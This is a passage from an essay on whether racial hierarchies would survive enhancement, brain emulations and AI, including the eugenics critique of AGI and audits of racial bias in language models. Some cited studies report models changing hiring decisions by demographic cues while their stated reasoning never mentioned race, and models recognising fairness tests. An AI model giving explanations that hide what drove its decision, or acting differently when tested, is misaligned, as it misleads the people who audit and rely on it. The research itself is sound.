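The strength of the example depends on how race is defined. If every group that others exclude as permanently different is a race, then race will almost certainly survive, because people seem able to exclude one another over anything. But we then learn little from that prediction about the racial groups that exist now. On Hochman's stricter definition, the Floridians become a race only if people come to see them as a major biological lineage, so that their children count as Floridians wherever they are born. Lentin (2022), in *Race as a technology*, also treats race as a tool for managing human difference, but says its main purpose is to maintain white supremacy. On that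 view, a future prejudice against Floridians or slow-running ems would be a different technology from race.

Historically, racial categories have been only loosely tied to fixed traits. New Orleans once classed some people as "octoroons", meaning one-eighth Black, who would be classed as Black there today. According to Jones and Jones, white Southerners in the 1860s described enslaved people as crafty and always plotting escape, but fifty years later they described Black Southerners as too ignorant to vote. The supposed inborn traits had reversed, but the same people remained at the bottom. This supports Ali's view that a racial order can outlast its justification. But Jones and Jones also repeat an example from the philosopher Michael Root: Minnesotans today would call Socrates white, but his fellow Athenians did not assign him a race. Athens had many slaves, so a society can be steeply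 unequal without having races.

### What people do with bodies they can change

Virtual worlds offer an early test of whether race still matters when people can change bodies. The psychologists Paul Eastwick and Wendi Gardner found racial bias against dark-skinned avatars in one such world, although, as Engadget (2008) pointed out, users could change their appearance instantly. *The influence of racial embodiment on racial bias in immersive virtual environments* found that participants who had a Black avatar in virtual reality showed more implicit racial bias afterwards than those who had a white one.

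A similar pattern appears in the prices of CryptoPunks, 10,000 computer-generated portraits, each 24 pixels wide, that collectors trade online. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that Black ones sold for 31% less than white ones with similar features. Buyers valued the portraits by skin colour even though the portraits have no ancestry.

People also give races to minds with no body. In 2023 Meta launched Liv, an AI profile that described itself as a "proud Black queer momma of two", and later withdrew it after public criticism. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Claire, Shi and colleagues (2026) had three language models play companions of various races and fill in psychological questionnaires. The instructions did not ask for any stereotype. Asian male characters scored as more submissive than white ones in all three models. In the models with openly available weights, Black, Hispanic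 and Indigenous male characters scored as more aggressive than white ones. In interviews with 12 users of AI companions, some rejected overt racial signals but still expected culturally distinctive answers.

So choosing a new body does not by itself make race disappear. But everyone in these studies grew up in a society that already had races, and the models learned from text written by such people. The results are good evidence about the first generation that can change its body, but much weaker evidence about beings who grow up where nobody's colour stays the same for long.

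### What a late start would do

Racial inequality could also persist through unequal access to enhancements, even if nobody cared about race any more. Suppose two groups have the same output until the first gets an enhancement that doubles its output every year. The second group gets the same enhancement three years later. By then the first group's output has doubled three times, so it produces eight times as much as the second. In general, if the delay is L years and output doubles every D years, the ratio of the first group's output to the second's is 2^(L/D).

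What happens next depends on how fast each group grows after year 3.

| Growth after year 3 | Early group, year 6 | Late group, year 6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both double every year | 64 | 8 | stays at 8 |
| Early group quadruples, late group doubles | 512 | 8 | widens to 64 |
| Early group doubles, late group quadruples | 64 | 64 | closes to 1 |
| Early group has reached a ceiling, late group doubles | 8 | 8 | closes to 1 |

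The ratio stays fixed if both groups use the same technology and neither learns from the other, but the absolute gap still grows, from 7 units in year 3 to 56 in year 6. The ratio grows if the early group uses its better minds to improve the enhancement and keeps the improvements to itself. The gap closes if latecomers can copy a finished technology without repeating the work of inventing it, as countries with few telephone lines did when they went straight to mobile phones. It also closes if enhancement has a natural limit. A government could close it sooner by taxing the early group and sharing the money.

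The transhumanist promise of wide access is incomplete without a date. Even if everyone has access after three years, the group that got it late may still be eight times poorer, and may stay that way.

The gap between races would be smaller than the gap between early adopters and latecomers, unless those two groups matched racial lines exactly. Imagine two races of equal size, with 60% of one and 20% of the other enhanced early. In year 3, average output is 5.2 in the first race and 2.4 in the second, a ratio of a little over two. Early adopters in the disadvantaged race would be eight times as productive as latecomers in the favoured one. Race would still matter in such a society, but it probably would not dominate, because when a person was enhanced would matter far more.

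### A world descended from a thousand people

Hanson's scenario is an extreme case of unequal access. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) explains that an employer who needs a thousand programmers could find one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times. Hanson calls all the copies of one human a "clan", and expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most wages and discriminate against rarer ones. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that he thinks at most about a thousand people would need to be scanned, most of them among the most productive on Earth. Each might have billions or even trillions of em descendants.

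The racial make-up of this population would depend on a tiny sample. A group that makes up a tenth of humanity but supplies 20 of the thousand originals would account for 2% of the clans. If employers copied those clans half as often as the rest, the group's share of ems would be about 1%. The group would then be rare among ems, but not necessarily ranked below the others. Hanson expects nearly all em wages to fall close to the cost of running the hardware, and he expects ems who are paid at all to earn about the same.

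A racial hierarchy seems more likely among the humans left behind. In Hanson's scenario, humans can no longer earn wages, but their total wealth rises fast because some of them own parts of the em economy. He advises people to prepare by holding assets that don't depend on wages, but a farm labourer with no savings can't do that. Since wealth today differs sharply by race, the share of people left with nothing to live on would probably differ by race too.

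The speed of an em economy would make a late start much worse. Hanson thinks such an economy might double in less than a month. If it doubled every month, it would double 36 times during a three-year delay, growing by a factor of about 69 billion. Growth would surely hit some limit first, and Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, so a group that started three years late would miss it.

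Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10% if we don't take them for granted. One of those assumptions was that ems would arrive while other AI was less than halfway to human ability. That now looks doubtful, because AI has advanced very quickly since 2016 and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. It now seems more likely that a few AI models will run as millions of copies than that a few people will, and these models would have no racial ancestry to pass on.

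### Is a hierarchy of humans and machines racial?

In *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, Daniel Estrada (2020) defines human supremacy as the view that public policy should systematically put human interests above others. He chose the term to echo white supremacy. He mainly criticises the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, who argued in 2010 that robots should be slaves, by which she meant servants that people own. She reasoned that when people give empathy to machines, they have less for other humans. She later apologised for using the word "slaves".

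Estrada argues that a policy that ranks humans above machines must classify humans as well as machines, if only so that nobody mistakes humans for robots. He thinks the institutions that would do this already mistreat some groups of people, so his argument does not depend on robots having feelings. He gives the example of Mexican activists who used automated Twitter accounts to spread a report on human rights abuses and get around state censorship. Removing the bots would have silenced the people behind them. He also mentions delivery robots in California that workers in Colombia steered for less than two dollars an hour. Someone who saw only a machine would overlook the badly paid person steering it.

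The danger is real, but Estrada goes too far in saying that supporters of human supremacy will "inevitably" fit people into systems of abuse. A website can check that a visitor is human without ranking its human visitors. The check would become a racial problem if, for example, it wrongly rejected one racial group more often than others. That depends on how well the check works and who can appeal its decisions.

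Estrada accepts that the analogy with white supremacy has limits. Comparing oppressed people with animals or machines can repeat an old insult, and enslaved people fought for their own freedom, which livestock cannot do. A deeper difference is that racial hierarchies rest on false beliefs about inborn differences between human groups, whereas the differences between humans and machines may be large and real. If a delivery robot has no experiences, putting a pedestrian's interests first wrongs nobody. If a superintelligence ruled over humans, its rule might be unjust, but not because of a false belief that humans were less intelligent.

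The analogy also fails on descent, because people assign race by lineage and a chatbot has no lineage. Em clans come closer, since every member descends from the same human, but a clan is more like an enormous family than a race. Prejudice between clans would become racial if ems grouped the clans by the ancestry of the humans they were copied from.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks most people would never see ems as human, and he predicts in a post for Econlib (2016) that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves. Hanson disagrees that slavery would be common, because ems would earn so little that owning them would bring hardly any profit. If Caplan is right and owners enslaved ems of every ancestry alike, the hierarchy would divide humans from ems rather than one race from another. But in an earlier post for Econlib (2016), he also asks why owners wouldn't mostly copy the most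 "robot-like" humans. An owner who wanted obedient workers and believed the stereotype that Asian men are submissive might choose whom to copy by race, and the slaves would be a racial underclass as well.

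## Did eugenics shape the goal of building superintelligence?

An owner who chose which minds to copy by their inherited traits would be practising something close to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who reproduces. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher and historian Émile Torres argue that eugenics also lies behind the wish to build superhuman minds. Their paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. Many developers see AGI as the last step before superintelligence.

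*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, argues that the values motivating much of the work on AGI come from twentieth-century British and American eugenics. It says that, as a result, racism and the eugenicists' other prejudices remain widespread among the people who build AGI, and that the systems they build harm marginalised groups. Even if historians confirmed the claim about origins, that would not prove the claim about harm.

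### From selective breeding to AGI

Francis Galton founded eugenics in the decades after Darwin. His followers wanted people with traits they valued to have more children, and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres think this first wave of eugenics declined in the 1970s. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when advances in genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation.

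Gebru and Torres connect the two waves through Julian Huxley, a British biologist. Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and served as president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, as Globaia notes in a digest of the paper. In 1962 he told a symposium that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", the eugenicists' word for a decline in inherited quality. In a public conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says the step from eugenics to transhumanism came when some eugenicists who hoped to breed the best possible version of humanity asked why they should stop there rather than create a superior species.

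Huxley's two roles are good evidence of a connection, but his biography can't show how much eugenics influenced the people who revived transhumanism about thirty years later.

Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle. In Torres's view, the other six movements grew out of it or share its members, funders and hopes.

| Movement | Central idea | Link to the rest of the bundle |
|---|---|---|
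| Transhumanism | People should use technology to exceed human limits | Huxley popularised the word |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order should expand without limit, helped by free markets | It was the first organised transhumanist movement, with an institute from 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform the world | Eliezer Yudkowsky, an Extropian in the 1990s, founded the Singularity Institute |
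| Cosmism | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel, its leading modern figure, popularised the term AGI |
| Rationalism | People can and should learn to reason better | Yudkowsky founded its main website, LessWrong, in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as possible | Its main organisation shared an office with Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford |
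| Longtermism | The far future matters enormously in ethics | Bostrom helped to found it |

Goertzel is the most direct link to AI. He co-wrote the first book on AGI, published in 2007, and his stated aim was "transhuman AGI". Gebru says she had expected a less direct connection and was surprised. Funding is another link. Jaiswal reports that billionaires close to these movements, such as Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have put tens of billions of dollars into them.

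Transhumanist hopes clearly motivated some of the people who founded and funded the pursuit of AGI. But others might have pursued it without those hopes, because a company that could sell a machine able to do any office job has a reason to build one, whatever its owners think about posthumans.

### IQ and race

Gebru and Torres's evidence that eugenic attitudes survive centres on IQ. Early eugenicists used IQ tests to separate the "fit" from the "feeble-minded", and Gebru and Torres see the same preoccupation in the modern movements. One of their examples is PELTIV, a score the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for rating people's expected long-term value. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, said that a candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points and that only people above 120 could gain them.

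Other examples concern race directly. Globaia's digest mentions messages from 1996 in which leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. In Truthdig, Torres adds that the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu took data linking IQ to poverty and crime from *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book co-written by Charles Murray, who argues that Black people are less intelligent than white people for genetic reasons. Torres also quotes a leaked email in which the blogger Scott Alexander called "human biodiversity", the idea that groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, "probably partially correct".

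At least one of Torres's examples is evidence against eugenic influence. In 2019 Yudkowsky worried on Twitter about falling IQ scores in Norway, but he noted that the fall appeared within families, so neither immigration nor the birth rates of less intelligent people could explain it. He evidently had in mind the explanation that an old-fashioned eugenicist would have tried first, but he ruled it out.

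People can value intelligence, even too much, without ranking races by it. PELTIV would have marked down most people of every race. It would have become a racial ranking if IQ tests favoured one race, and Gebru thinks they do, because white men designed them around their own idea of cleverness.

Torres says that once you start looking for discriminatory attitudes in these communities, they "pop up everywhere". But anyone who searches thirty years of emails, blogs and podcasts from a large and talkative community will find some shocking remarks. To learn whether such remarks are more common among longtermists than among economists or software engineers, somebody would have to search comparable samples from each group.

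### Bostrom's email and his "dysgenic" passage

The best-known item is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student in London. In a discussion of offensive ways of communicating, he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people and that he thought this was true. He said he meant average IQ and might have the facts wrong, and he denied disliking Black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. He then used a racial slur to show how he expected most people to hear his sentence.

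Torres came across the email in 2022. In January 2023, having heard that somebody was searching the archive, Bostrom published it himself with an apology, *Apology for an Old Email*. He completely repudiated the message, called the slur repulsive, and wrote that the email did not accurately represent his views, "then or now". He blamed unequal access to education, nutrients and healthcare for unequal outcomes, including some gaps in cognitive capacity. However, he did not say that his claim about race and IQ was false. He wrote that whether genes contribute to differences between groups was outside his expertise and that he would leave the question to others.

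Torres concludes that Bostrom probably still believes the original claim. Some effective altruists were unhappy too, and one wrote in *Nick Bostrom’s Apology for an Old Email*, a discussion on the movement's forum, that Bostrom seemed as if he might still hold these views "to some degree". Oxford University investigated and told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, a finding he quotes below the apology. The apology neither supports Torres's conclusion nor fully retracts the claim, because Bostrom disowned the email as a whole but left open the factual question it raised.

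A passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* matters more to the argument about AI, because the paper helped to launch the study of existential risk. It lists "dysgenic" pressures (the quotation marks are Bostrom's) among the things that might permanently hold humanity back. Bostrom wrote that intellectual achievement and fertility seemed to be negatively correlated "in some places", and that if this continued for long enough, humans might evolve into a more fertile but "less brainy" species. Torres sees a racial meaning here, because white people had lower birth rates than other groups at the time.

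Torres's quotation stops there, but Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the past century, though it was unclear whether this reflected real gains. He added that parents would soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence and health, and that evolution was too slow to matter before other developments made the issue "moot". He also thought such scenarios were much less likely than sudden extinction. Bostrom was therefore not calling for anyone to have fewer children, but he treated a fall in inherited intelligence as a danger to civilisation, as the eugenicists had, and mentioned genetic selection as a possible way to offset it.

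The link to race is clearer in a later text, a 2017 book chapter in which Bostrom and Sandberg repeated the point about IQ and fertility. Torres checked the chapter's references and found that one of the cited papers reported that "nonwhites average more children and lower test scores". Citing a paper doesn't commit an author to everything in it, but this example shows how racial assumptions can enter an argument through its sources, even when its author never mentions race.

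Bostrom's 2002 paper also warns that a small group could control the first superintelligence and impose its own values on the whole posthuman world, which is hard to reconcile with Gebru and Torres's picture. A regime that used the machine to entrench white rule would be an example, so Bostrom's framework could count a permanent racial order as an existential catastrophe.

### Coercion and individual choice

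Between 1909 and 1979, California sterilised about 20,000 people against their will. Transhumanists say they reject such programmes and all the beliefs behind them. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which Bostrom mostly wrote, condemns the coercion in earlier eugenics programmes and rejects their "racialist and classist assumptions". In his apology, Bostrom says he does not support eugenics in the common sense of the word. He favours wide parental choice, including some choices that would enhance a healthy child. He points out that bioethicists sometimes use "eugenics" broadly enough to cover the genetic screening of embryos during IVF.

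Philosophers call the voluntary version "liberal eugenics". Torres accepts that it differs in principle from the authoritarian kind but thinks it would end up restricting freedom. Suppose most parents in a city select embryos for high test scores. Schools then raise their entrance requirements, and insurers start charging more to parents who refuse. Parents would be under heavy pressure to select embryos even though nobody forced them to.

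Free choice doesn't guarantee racial equality either. If a company built its genetic scores mostly from the DNA of people of European descent, the scores would probably be less accurate for other people. A Nigerian couple could pay the same as a Norwegian couple and get a smaller benefit, even if nobody at the company intended to treat them differently.

These are reasons to worry about liberal eugenics, but they don't make it the same thing as forced sterilisation. Much of Gebru and Torres's argument depends on how broadly "eugenics" is defined. Transhumanism is a form of eugenics if the word covers any deliberate attempt to improve human traits. But the word horrifies people because of forced sterilisation and Nazi racial policy, which are a small part of what that definition covers. An argument that starts with the broad meaning and ends with the narrow one leaves out what it most needs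 to prove, which is that transhumanism shares what makes those policies horrifying. Applying the word to AGI stretches it even further, since a machine trained from scratch has no genes.

### Do the seven movements share an ideology?

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer for the magazine *Asterisk*, grants that the acronym captures something, because many technologists assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who appear to disagree about everything. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws.

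Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. A label that covers both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen can't be used to predict what either will do. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, whereas Andreessen thinks delay will lead to the deaths of sick and starving people whom AI could have saved.

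Torres partly answers Brennan's objection in the conversation with Gebru, saying that the movement's optimists and "doomers" share a vision of a digital paradise in space and disagree mainly about how likely AI is to kill us on the way. The 2024 paper also concedes that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, so the objection applies more to Torres's journalism than to the paper. Brennan also spends most of the essay on ethics and strange thought experiments, and says little about the history of eugenics.

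The progressive transhumanist James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to the TESCREAL thesis in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They liken the thesis to a conspiracy theory and defend a left-wing tradition of thinking about the technological future. Hughes himself doesn't fit the thesis neatly, because he wants everyone to have access to enhancement, while the Extropians trusted free markets to distribute it. This disagreement matters more for predicting the racial effects of enhancement than their shared belief that enhancement is good.

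Mollie Gleiberman takes the opposite view from Brennan, that the connections are closer than they look. In *Effective Altruism*, she calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that its leaders and funders have presented transhumanist goals first as humanitarian aid and then as the prevention of existential risk. This claim about strategy requires evidence of what the leaders intended, because a shift from malaria to AI would look the same from outside if they had simply changed their minds.

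### Replacing humanity

Torres extended the argument after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence, which seems an odd position for people who supposedly long for it. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres argues that the book hides its authors' real hopes:

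1. Yudkowsky and Soares do want superintelligence, once somebody knows how to control it.
2. When they speak of "humanity", they include any posthuman descendants we might have.
3. If *Homo sapiens* died out and left such descendants, they would therefore not call it human extinction.
4. Our species would disappear in the future they hope for, as well as in the one they fear.

Torres calls this "digital eugenics", because its aim is to replace humanity with something supposedly better.

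The passages Torres quotes support the first step. In 2024 the institute Soares runs wrote that never building smarter-than-human systems would be "tragic", but that humanity should build them "only once we know how to do so safely". Torres acknowledges this condition, writing that the two men want superintelligence as quickly as possible but think we aren't ready for it yet.

The evidence for the fourth step is mixed. Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun, but Torres reports that he also denied that we face this choice. In another conversation he mused about clearing people off the Earth and leaving it as a park, which could mean moving them rather than killing them. He also saw a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without improving their brains, which would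 make little sense if he planned to eliminate them.

One of Yudkowsky's remarks does resemble eugenics. He doubted whether it would be ethical to have an ordinary child once enhanced children were possible, and compared doing so to deliberately having a severely disabled child. This comparison ranks possible children by their capacities, as Galton's followers did, but does not rank them by race. If Torres is right about the whole plan, it would end all human races rather than put one in power over the others.

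Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, disputes the idea that posthumans would have to replace us. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) reviews two critical books, by Adam Becker and Adam Kirsch, but some of his points also apply to Gebru and Torres's paper. He argues that new forms of life don't generally wipe out the old ones. Bacteria found more places to live after complex cells evolved, and birds flourished alongside mammals. He adds that most living transhumanists do not regard the extinction of ordinary humans as necessary or desirable.

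This is some reassurance about extinction, although the Neanderthals did die out. It gives no reassurance about hierarchy, because a weaker group can survive alongside a stronger one and still be in danger from it.

Ćirković also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence impossible while demanding rules to stop companies from building it. The objection doesn't apply to Gebru and Torres, who argue that trying to build superintelligence does harm whether or not it succeeds.

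Ćirković uses "transhumanism" for any thought or action that assumes people can improve the human condition through knowledge, which would include vaccination. A definition this broad makes transhumanism too easy to defend, just as a very broad definition of eugenics makes it too easy to condemn.

### What an idea's ancestry can show

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether an idea is true or good only by where it came from. For example, Galton developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression while studying heredity, and researchers now use regression to measure racial discrimination in pay. Galton's role in developing the method is no reason to distrust their results.

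Gebru and Torres don't commit the fallacy, because their case doesn't rest on ancestry alone. They also claim that the old attitudes are still present, which people can check by looking at the movements today. Knowing the movements' ancestry helps people decide what to check. A historian who knows about Galton and Huxley will ask how an organisation measures talent, whose DNA an enhancement company has studied, and whether "general" intelligence means the skills of one kind of person, which somebody who had never heard of eugenics might not think to ask.

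An idea's origins also become less informative as its followers change. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres divide the study of existential risk into three waves. The first was based on an explicitly transhumanist worldview, while the second grew out of longtermism and effective altruism. If Torres is right that the field has changed this much since about 2000, Huxley's beliefs in 1957 are a poor guide to what its members believe today.

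The argument about present harm depends even less on the history of eugenics. Jaiswal summarises it as an engineering argument. Engineers can test a program that reads chest X-rays because they know what it is for, but nobody can design a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Such systems also consume enormous resources, and describing them as human-like helps companies avoid blame for what the systems do. A company that built the same system purely for profit would cause the same harms, so finding those harms doesn't confirm that eugenics caused them.

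The history is a still weaker guide to the distant future. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about every movement and founder, eugenic ideas bear mainly on whether people would rank races, and much less on whether races would survive or a ranking would last. People who already grade human worth by intelligence might accept a racial order more readily if told that races differed in intelligence. But a laboratory that had no link to transhumanism but was run by a racist would be more dangerous in this respect than one whose founders admired Huxley and offered its benefits to everyone on equal terms.

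## Do today's AI systems disadvantage people by race?

An AI company's products may not treat people the way its founders' beliefs suggest, but researchers can test the products. Employers already use language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, to help decide whom to interview. Tests of these models are relevant to the claim about machines, that advanced AI systems would themselves rank people by race.

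The results seem to conflict. Most recent models treat applicants with Black-sounding names the same as applicants with white-sounding names, or slightly better. But several models judge the same thought more harshly when it is written in a dialect associated with Black Americans.

### The paired-résumé test

Economists first used this test on human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some had names common among white Americans, such as Emily, and others had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha. The résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in callback rates.

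In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the test on 14 language models. They made up four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but different names. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering them a phone interview.

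GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs, and these pairs don't affect the gap between the two groups. In the rest, the answer was yes for only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, so the yes rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white-coded names, a larger gap than among human employers.

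None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-coded names. These are some of the results:

| Model | Gap (points) | Names favoured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 | White-coded |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 3.01 | Black-coded |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.61 | Black-coded |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60 | Black-coded |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 | Black-coded |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70 | Black-coded |
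| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 0.16 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 0.14 | No clear gap |

A gap in favour of Black applicants is still racial discrimination, and Gao and colleagues regard both directions as unfair.

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the study, so the apparent reversal after that year depends on a single model. The test was also simpler than real hiring. The models could give only one-word answers, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some models can do before answering. Names were the only sign of race, so the results don't cover applicants who reveal their race in other ways.

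### How the test changes the result

More realistic prompts can produce much larger gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instructed every model not to discriminate, which kept racial gaps close to zero in a test without company details. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, as described on its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap in one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the models and prompts, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

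The phrases praising diversity on Meta's careers page do not seem to explain the gap, which stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted them all. Asking three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal any of this. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed. Its explanations never mentioned race or gender, so an employer who read them to check for discrimination would not have found any.

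Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal representations while the models processed résumés. A model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the line between the two averages as the model's representation of race. They then shifted every activation along that line to its midpoint, so that Black and white applicants had the same position on it. This brought every gap below 2.5 points, and most below 1 point. It also worked when a résumé didn't mention race but listed an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black.

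An audit of newer models found almost no racial effect. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and emergency medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any racial effect measured, or more.

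A model might treat races equally only because it recognises a test. When candidates differed only in name, the models ranked them all equal, and when asked what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also hid the racial comparison among applications of varying quality. The models then volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time, and still showed no clear racial gap. This makes the result more convincing, at least for hiring. The rankings for lending and triage were less precise and could have missed a small racial penalty.

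A name alone is a weak signal of race or gender, so Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues also used pronouns, club memberships and languages in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026). They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by about 1% to 3%. The racial differences were less consistent across models.

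In a side check in the same study, four models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the models treat white people as the unmarked norm, because the white versions mentioned only things like a university alumni network and local volunteering, and a careful human reader might not have guessed either.

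The wording of a job advert matters too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, explicitly gave six small models each candidate's race and had them score how well a job suited the candidate. Each job title had two adverts, one that welcomed applicants from under-represented groups and one that asked for things like "seamless cultural fit". The second version sharply lowered the scores of non-white candidates. These lower scores may correctly reflect that such a company would be less welcoming, but a job site that used the models would then steer Black candidates away from the company and leave its workforce as white as before.

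### Judging people by how they write

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For example, "I be happy" means the speaker is usually happy. A person who writes in this dialect gives readers a clue about their race without stating it.

Linguists have long studied attitudes to dialects with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted it to language models and called the result matched-guise probing. It works as follows:

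1. Take a tweet in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and a standard English version with the same meaning.
2. Put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be".
3. Record how probable the model finds each of a list of adjectives as the next word.
4. Compare the probabilities for the two versions, and average over many tweets.

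A convenient score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the African American English version and 1% after the standard one, the score would be ln(2/1), or about 0.69. A score of zero would mean that dialect made no difference.

Hofmann and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant", but its top adjectives for people who wrote in African American English included "suspicious" and "ignorant". Across the models, these hidden stereotypes most resembled the ones that psychologists recorded among Americans in 1933.

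The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they sentenced 27.7% of African American English users to death, compared with 22.8% of standard English users. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against non-standard English caused these results and concluded that it could not adequately explain them.

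These models are now old, but later work has found the same pattern in newer ones. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning. LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They saw the tweets either one at a time or in pairs, as a recruiter comparing two applicants would.

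Kondapally and colleagues report the results as Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the models saw one tweet at a time, most effects were small or moderate, and the effect for articulateness was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. When they saw both tweets together, the effects were generally larger, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. That model gave the standard tweets an average of 3.31 for articulateness and the African American English ones 1.83. For laziness, the averages were 2.12 and 3.02. Only determination showed almost no difference.

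Other versions of LLaMA were biased in the same direction, but their effects in the side-by-side test were smaller than those of LLaMA-3.1-8B, and judging tweets side by side did not consistently strengthen their bias. LLaMA-3.1-8B refused to score about 40% of the single tweets but only 11% of the pairs, so its results for the two conditions cover partly different tweets, which makes comparing them less reliable.

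A model can also disadvantage a dialect by replacing it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes tests of six open models on more than 17,000 real tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole multiple-choice test, most models chose standard English even when the preceding text was in African American English. The exceptions were Gemma-3, which usually matched the writer's dialect, and DeepSeek-R1, which chose each option about half the time.

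A preference for standard English does not by itself rank people, but the same models often labeled a tweet's emotion differently after it was translated into standard English. Even after the researchers excluded most cases where translation might have changed the meaning, between 13% and 48% of tweets got a different label (positive, negative or neutral). A company that used such a model to sort customer complaints could misjudge how angry its Black customers were.

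### Stating a race and sounding like a member of it

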